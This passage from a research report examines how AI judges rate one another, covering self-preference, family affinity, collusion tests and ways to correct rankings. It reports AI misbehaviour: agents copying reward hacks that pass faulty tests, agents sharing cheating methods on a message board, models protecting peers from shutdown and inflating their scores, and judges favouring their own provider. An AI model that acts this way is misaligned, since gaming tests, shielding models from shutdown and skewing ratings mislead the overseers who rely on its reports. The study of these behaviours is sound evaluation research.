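The EBU's general rules are less convincing than this case. They set five checks, including whether a jury departs from the taste of other juries, whether similar patterns recur and whether anyone benefits. A vote is irregular if the answer to more than two is yes and the EBU's voting partner and an independent monitor confirm the finding. An honest bloc with unusual tastes could fail all three of these checks.

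### What AI judges do when they see their peers

No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI judges exchange favourable ratings, but some have tested whether models respond to one another. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had four open-weight models answer 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Each model then answered again after reading replies that the researchers had written and attributed to six named people. Judges rated the same revised answer twice, once with those replies visible and once without.

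The replies affected the answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the average estimated probability that an answer endorsed a particular false claim was 14.2% without replies, 32.6% when all six replies made that claim, and 9.0% when all six were correct.

The visible replies also affected the ratings of identical answers, in directions that varied by judge. On TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B gave higher ratings when the visible replies were all correct and lower ones when they were all wrong. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed. Removing ratings within the same model family did not reverse the effect for any open-weight judge, so family preference was not the cause.

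A judge's ratings can therefore shift when it learns more about the setting, even if it has no partner to favour. A test that reveals names should allow for this. The experiment shows nothing about mutual rating, because the peers were invented and could not rate the judge or return a favour.

### Cheating that spreads without an agreement

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether AI agents copy one another's cheating. The 17 experiments used six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, labelled as accepted or rejected.

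When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not stop agents from copying them. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

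Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating also depended on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

The agents acted together without needing an agreement. When the cheater sent a chat message endorsing the cheat, 53 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. Seeing the cheat in the record mattered more than being invited to copy it. But these agents were not rating one another, and a cheater gained nothing when a teammate copied the cheat. The experiments show that a habit can spread through a group of agents, but not that agents trade favours.

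### Coordination between copies

Identical models can make the same choice even without a record. Vaid told 68 agents, each working alone, only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 30 of them cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 agents who weren't told this. The 30 had no contact with one another, but they were copies of one model reading the same instructions.

The same can happen in judging. Suppose two judges must each choose a winner from eight equally good answers. If both choose at random, they agree 12.5% of the time. If they are copies of a model that chooses one particular answer 60% of the time and the other seven equally often, they agree about 38% of the time (author's own calculation). Copies could also reason their way to the same strategy, such as marking down a rival. Blocking messages between them would not prevent this. Although such agreement isn't collusion,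 it can distort a ranking just as much.

Shared dispositions also make real incidents hard to interpret. In a 2026 incident, OpenAI agents used a message board to share ways of cheating on a task. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have spread the cheating or attracted agents already inclined to it.

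Some evidence suggests that some models favour others. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) found that models sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown without being told to, and did so more for models that had cooperated with them. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, lists inflated scores as one form of this protection. The greater protection for cooperative models resembles a response to earlier favours, but it goes in one direction, and a deal would also require the protected model to return the favour.

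### Testing every pair

Accurate overall rankings don't rule out a deal between two models either. In the 12-model panel of Margalit and colleagues, peer scores closely tracked the share of correct answers on two benchmarks. But each model has 11 peers, so if one partner raised its scores for a model by one point, that model's average would rise by only 0.09. An analyst has to examine individual pairs to find such a deal.

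Testing every pair of models for collusion risks false alarms. A panel of 12 has 66 pairs, so a test with a 5% error rate would flag about three of them even if there were no deals. With eight models and 28 pairs, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 76%, treating the tests as independent. The problem is worse when deals are rare. If one pair in 1,000 has a deal and the test detects 80% of deals, it will flag about 51 pairs in every 1,000, of which on average fewer than one will have a deal (author's own calculations).

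A stricter threshold reduces these errors, as does testing the correlation across the whole panel before looking at single pairs. The analyst can then check any flagged pair on new prompts, which helps rule out chance. New prompts don't correct a poor model of taste, though. If the map misses something that Ash and Birch both like, their extra marks will appear again, and more data will make the pair look more suspicious.

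## Correcting rankings and choosing panels

An evaluator who has estimated leniency, merit and affinity still has to decide how to count the ratings in the ranking. They can drop self-ratings, drop ratings between models of the same family, balance the model families on the panel, subtract the estimated affinity, or give some judges more weight. None of these options removes the effect of a preference that the whole panel shares.

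### Dropping self-ratings

The published averages from the clinical study by Ansari and colleagues are enough to try the simplest correction. Each model's mean rank combines the rank from its own judge with the ranks from seven outside judges:

mean rank = (own rank + 7 × outside rank) / 8

Rank bias is the outside rank minus the own rank, so

outside rank = mean rank + rank bias / 8

GPT-5.6 Sol moves from 4.30 to 4.30 + 2.94/8 = 4.67, and Claude Sonnet 5 moves from 4.39 to 4.39 + 0.65/8 = 4.47. Fourth and fifth place change over (author's own calculation, as is the rest of the table):

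| Model | Published mean rank | Without its own vote | Also adjusted for the remaining judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 3.65 | 3.67 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 4.67 | 4.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 4.47 | 4.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 4.71 | 4.69 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 6.61 | 6.60 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 7.03 | 7.01 |

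The last column is needed because, with self-rankings removed, each model is ranked by a different panel. Sol puts its own answer at about 1.7 on average, leaving the other seven an average place of 4.9, while Qwen 3.8 27B puts its own at about 6.7, leaving the others an average of 4.2. Every model except Sol is still ranked by the Sol judge, so Sol's 4.67 is slightly too favorable. An additive model fitted to the 56 remaining cells, with one effect per judge and one per candidate, corrects for this. Sol then drops level with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

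Errors in the bias estimates are unlikely to explain the swap between Sol and Sonnet. The two swap whenever Sol's rank bias exceeds Sonnet's by more than 0.72 places, and the estimated difference is 2.29. But the new order is not necessarily closer to clinical quality. If Sol was right about its own answers, dropping its vote discarded good information, and only the unfinished physician review could show whether it was right.

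Same-family votes also remain. Judges in this study placed a sibling's answers about 1.16 places higher than outsiders did. If this preference were equal across models, dropping the sibling's vote as well would add about 1.16/7, or 0.17 places, to every model's rank and leave the order unchanged. If the two GPT judges favor each other as much as they favor themselves, Sol would fall further. The published averages don't give sibling preference by model, so they don't show which model is fifth.

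### Dropping ratings from relatives

Dropping all ratings within a family removes family preference as well as self-preference, but it discards more data. With four families of two models each, it discards a quarter of the scores. Pairwise judging loses more, because it requires dropping every comparison in which either answer comes from the judge's family. That is 13 of each judge's 28 pairs, or 46% (author's own calculation).

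In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a preregistered study (one with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance), Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena that already had human votes. The comparisons covered nine systems, and each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders. Excluding comparisons that involved a judge's own provider would have removed a similar share of the data, 31% to 63%, so Han and Kim kept them and measured the judges' preference for their own providers' systems instead.

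Their measurements suggest the exclusion would have missed much of the problem. Relative to human voters, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured their own provider's systems over other providers' by 13 to 19 percentage points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured other providers' systems by 14 points. GPT-6 Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's systems but scored Anthropic's about 25 points higher than the voters did, a preference that a rule based on company names would not remove.

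### Changing the judge's provider

Han and Kim mainly wanted to know whether a conclusion is safer when a judge from another provider repeats it. They found that rankings depended heavily on the judge, although they had predicted that rankings would be stable across judges even if single verdicts were not. Nine systems make 36 pairs, and the rankings from Haiku and Flash-Lite each ordered two of those pairs differently from the human ranking. Opus and Sonnet each differed on six and Luna on 15 (report author's conversion from the published rank correlations, which ran from 0.89 down to 0.17).

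They then took the 23 pairs of systems on which human voters had a clear preference:

| Judge or judges | Clear conclusions | Conclusions that match the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

Requiring a second judge removed most of Luna's mistakes, but it left 15 of the 23 pairs undecided. It didn't help with the two better judges, because their only mistake was one they shared. Without human votes, an evaluator who sees two judges agree can't tell whether they are right or share a mistake.

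More verdicts from the same judge didn't help much either. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reached the voters' conclusion on 22 of the 23 pairs with 25 verdicts per pair, while Luna failed to do so on 16 pairs with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

The study is small, and its result on replication depends on Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off. Han and Kim also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, citing a logistical reason. The reference is popular taste in 2025, so a judge that departs from it may be applying a stricter standard.

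### Balancing the families

Giving every family the same number of judges keeps all the data. It cancels family preference if each family favours its own by the same amount, but in the clinical study the GPT and Qwen judges differed too much in how strongly they did so. It also can't help a candidate whose family has no judge. In Han and Kim's study, neither Mistral nor Alibaba had a judge on the panel, and all five judges rated their systems lower than the voters did. We would expect this if the other candidates gained from having judges from their own families, but the judges may instead have rated those systems lower because of their style.

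The main drawback of a balanced panel is that several judges have to mark every answer. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes rotating the judges instead. Suppose the budget allows five marks per model on each question. Five judges could all mark one answer, or the model could write five answers and each judge could mark a different one. Both plans give every judge equal weight, but the second also averages over variation between the model's answers.

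Zhu and colleagues tested this with five models that answered and judged the 80 questions in MT-Bench. They took the average of all the judges on all the answers as the correct ranking and counted how often each plan put a different model first:

| How the evaluator spends five marks per question | Wrong model in first place |
|---|---|
| One judge marks all five answers | 51% |
| A randomly chosen judge marks each answer | 33% |
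| All five judges mark one answer | 27% |
| Each judge marks a different answer | 20% |

Rotation reproduces the panel's average using only one judge per answer, but a model's vote for itself still counts for a fifth of its score. Rotation also measures affinity poorly, because no two judges mark the same answer, so differences between the answers add noise to every comparison between judges.

### Subtracting the estimated affinity

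In a complete table, subtracting double-centred affinities from the ratings doesn't change any candidate's average, because the affinities sum to zero down each column. Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm would keep their averages of 6, 7, 6 and 5.

The correction changes the ranking only if the model specifies which judges are impartial. A self term does so by treating the outside judges as the baseline. If each judge has its own self term, unconstrained by a prior, that term fits the judge's self-rating perfectly, which has the same effect as dropping self-ratings. If all judges share one self term, every candidate in a complete panel loses the same amount, so the order stays the same and Sol would keep fourth place. Drawing the self terms from a common distribution gives a result between these two, but Sol would still lose fourth place because its bias is so large and precisely measured.

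A latent space map can also correct for closeness between models that nobody knew were related. The evaluator then has to choose whether to rank candidates by average appeal or by appeal at zero distance, which can produce different rankings. A reasonable choice is to use the fitted model to predict the ratings that a specified panel would give, such as one that weights every family equally and excludes self-ratings. Errors in the estimated distances affect this prediction, so on a small panel it may be less reliable than dropping the suspect ratings.

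### Weighting judges by reliability

Some judges contribute little to a ranking because they barely distinguish the candidates, and reducing their weight removes noise. In the MT-Bench experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B gave all five models average scores between 7.87 and 8.02, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them averages between 5.99 and 8.68.

*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates such weights without human labels. It fits the sharpness model described earlier to the probability a judge gives to each answer being better, rather than only to the judge's choice. The method therefore works only with judges that reveal those probabilities.

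They tested eight small open models on summaries of 100 news articles. The rank correlation with human scores was 0.452 when they averaged the judges' probabilities, 0.494 with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 0.505 with the reliability weights. Gemma 2 9B reached 0.504 by itself. The weighted jury was about as good as its best member, which is useful to an evaluator who doesn't know which member is best.

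The estimated reliability of each judge correlated at 0.72 with how well it agreed with people, and at 0.90 with its consistency, meaning how rarely it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. But consistency is a doubtful stand-in for accuracy, because a judge that always picks the longer answer never contradicts itself. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that, without outside labels, their method can't distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

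Even weights based on the correct answers help little if the judges make the same mistakes. Kohli tried weighting the nine judges by their true accuracy, and also tried an established method that estimates each judge's pattern of errors. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. On a second set of sentence pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right 84.2% of the time and the full panel 77.7%. An average group of five judges already had 90% of the full panel's effective votes, so the other four added little.

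### Pulling judges towards their consensus

Another automatic correction changes the verdicts themselves. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a separate Elo rating of the candidates for each judge. Elo is the chess system that raises a player's rating after a win, by more if the win was unexpected. For each comparison, a small neural network takes as input how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same prompt. It then sets how far the ratings move and softens the verdict. Training adjusts the network to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges.

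Ten models served as both judges and candidates. On 100 prompts outside the training data, correction reduced the spread between judges by 63% and raised the average judge's correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. But the plain average of the ten judges had a correlation of 0.89, so an evaluator who already had all ten sets of verdicts would have done better to average them.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that couldn't see the judge's own answer. The judges then agreed even more closely, but their correlation with people fell to 0.51, lower than before any correction. So greater agreement between judges is not evidence that a correction has worked.

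Moving judges towards their consensus leaves the panel's average error unchanged. Suppose three judges overrate long answers by 4 points and a fourth rates them correctly. The consensus overrates them by 3 points. If all four judges adopt it, their errors still add up to 12 points, and the accurate judge is now wrong too. Zhang and colleagues accept that their method may reinforce a bias that most of the judges share.

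Reliability weights can fail in the same way. The model by Qian and colleagues fits one set of merits for all judges, so a judge with unusual but correct views may look unreliable. Even unanimity is weak evidence. Han and Kim cite an analysis by Arena (2026), the company that runs Chatbot Arena, which found that when twelve AI judges all chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Some of that disagreement must come from careless or unusual human votes.

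### A panel that could support the corrections

A better panel makes these corrections less dependent on assumptions. Eight families would be a sensible minimum, because a flat map of eight points leaves seven contrasts for testing the map. Each family needs at least two models, and some should have three or more, so that the evaluator can compare a judge's support for itself with its support for several siblings. Models known to have been trained on the outputs of another developer's model are also worth including, because they show whether closeness follows training or the company name.

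Every judge should see every answer, in both orders. With 16 models, pairwise judging would take 120 × 2 × 16 = 3,840 comparisons per prompt. If each judge instead ranked all the answers twice, with the list shown in a random order and then in reverse, it would take 32 rankings (author's own calculation). The judge can score the answers in the same call, as in the clinical study, so the evaluator can estimate leniency from the scores and affinity from the ranks. If 16 long answers are too many for one list, overlapping lists of eight would still link all the models.

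An evaluator could have every judge mark every answer on a few hundred prompts to estimate leniency and affinity, then rotate the judges on the rest to measure each model's average with fewer ratings. Each model should answer some of the fully judged prompts more than once.

It is best to collect outside scores (about 100 per candidate, as calculated earlier) on the same prompts, because people and judges then mark identical answers. Arena already combines human and model judgments in a system called AutoEval. A model trained to predict human votes judges the new contestant, while live human votes place the others. The human votes anchor the scale, but the accuracy of the new contestant's score still depends on the automatic judge having no affinity for it, so some people should vote on its answers as well.

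Finally, the evaluator should publish the ranking with and without each correction, along with each judge's results. If two models change places between defensible methods, as Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro do, the evaluator should report them as tied.
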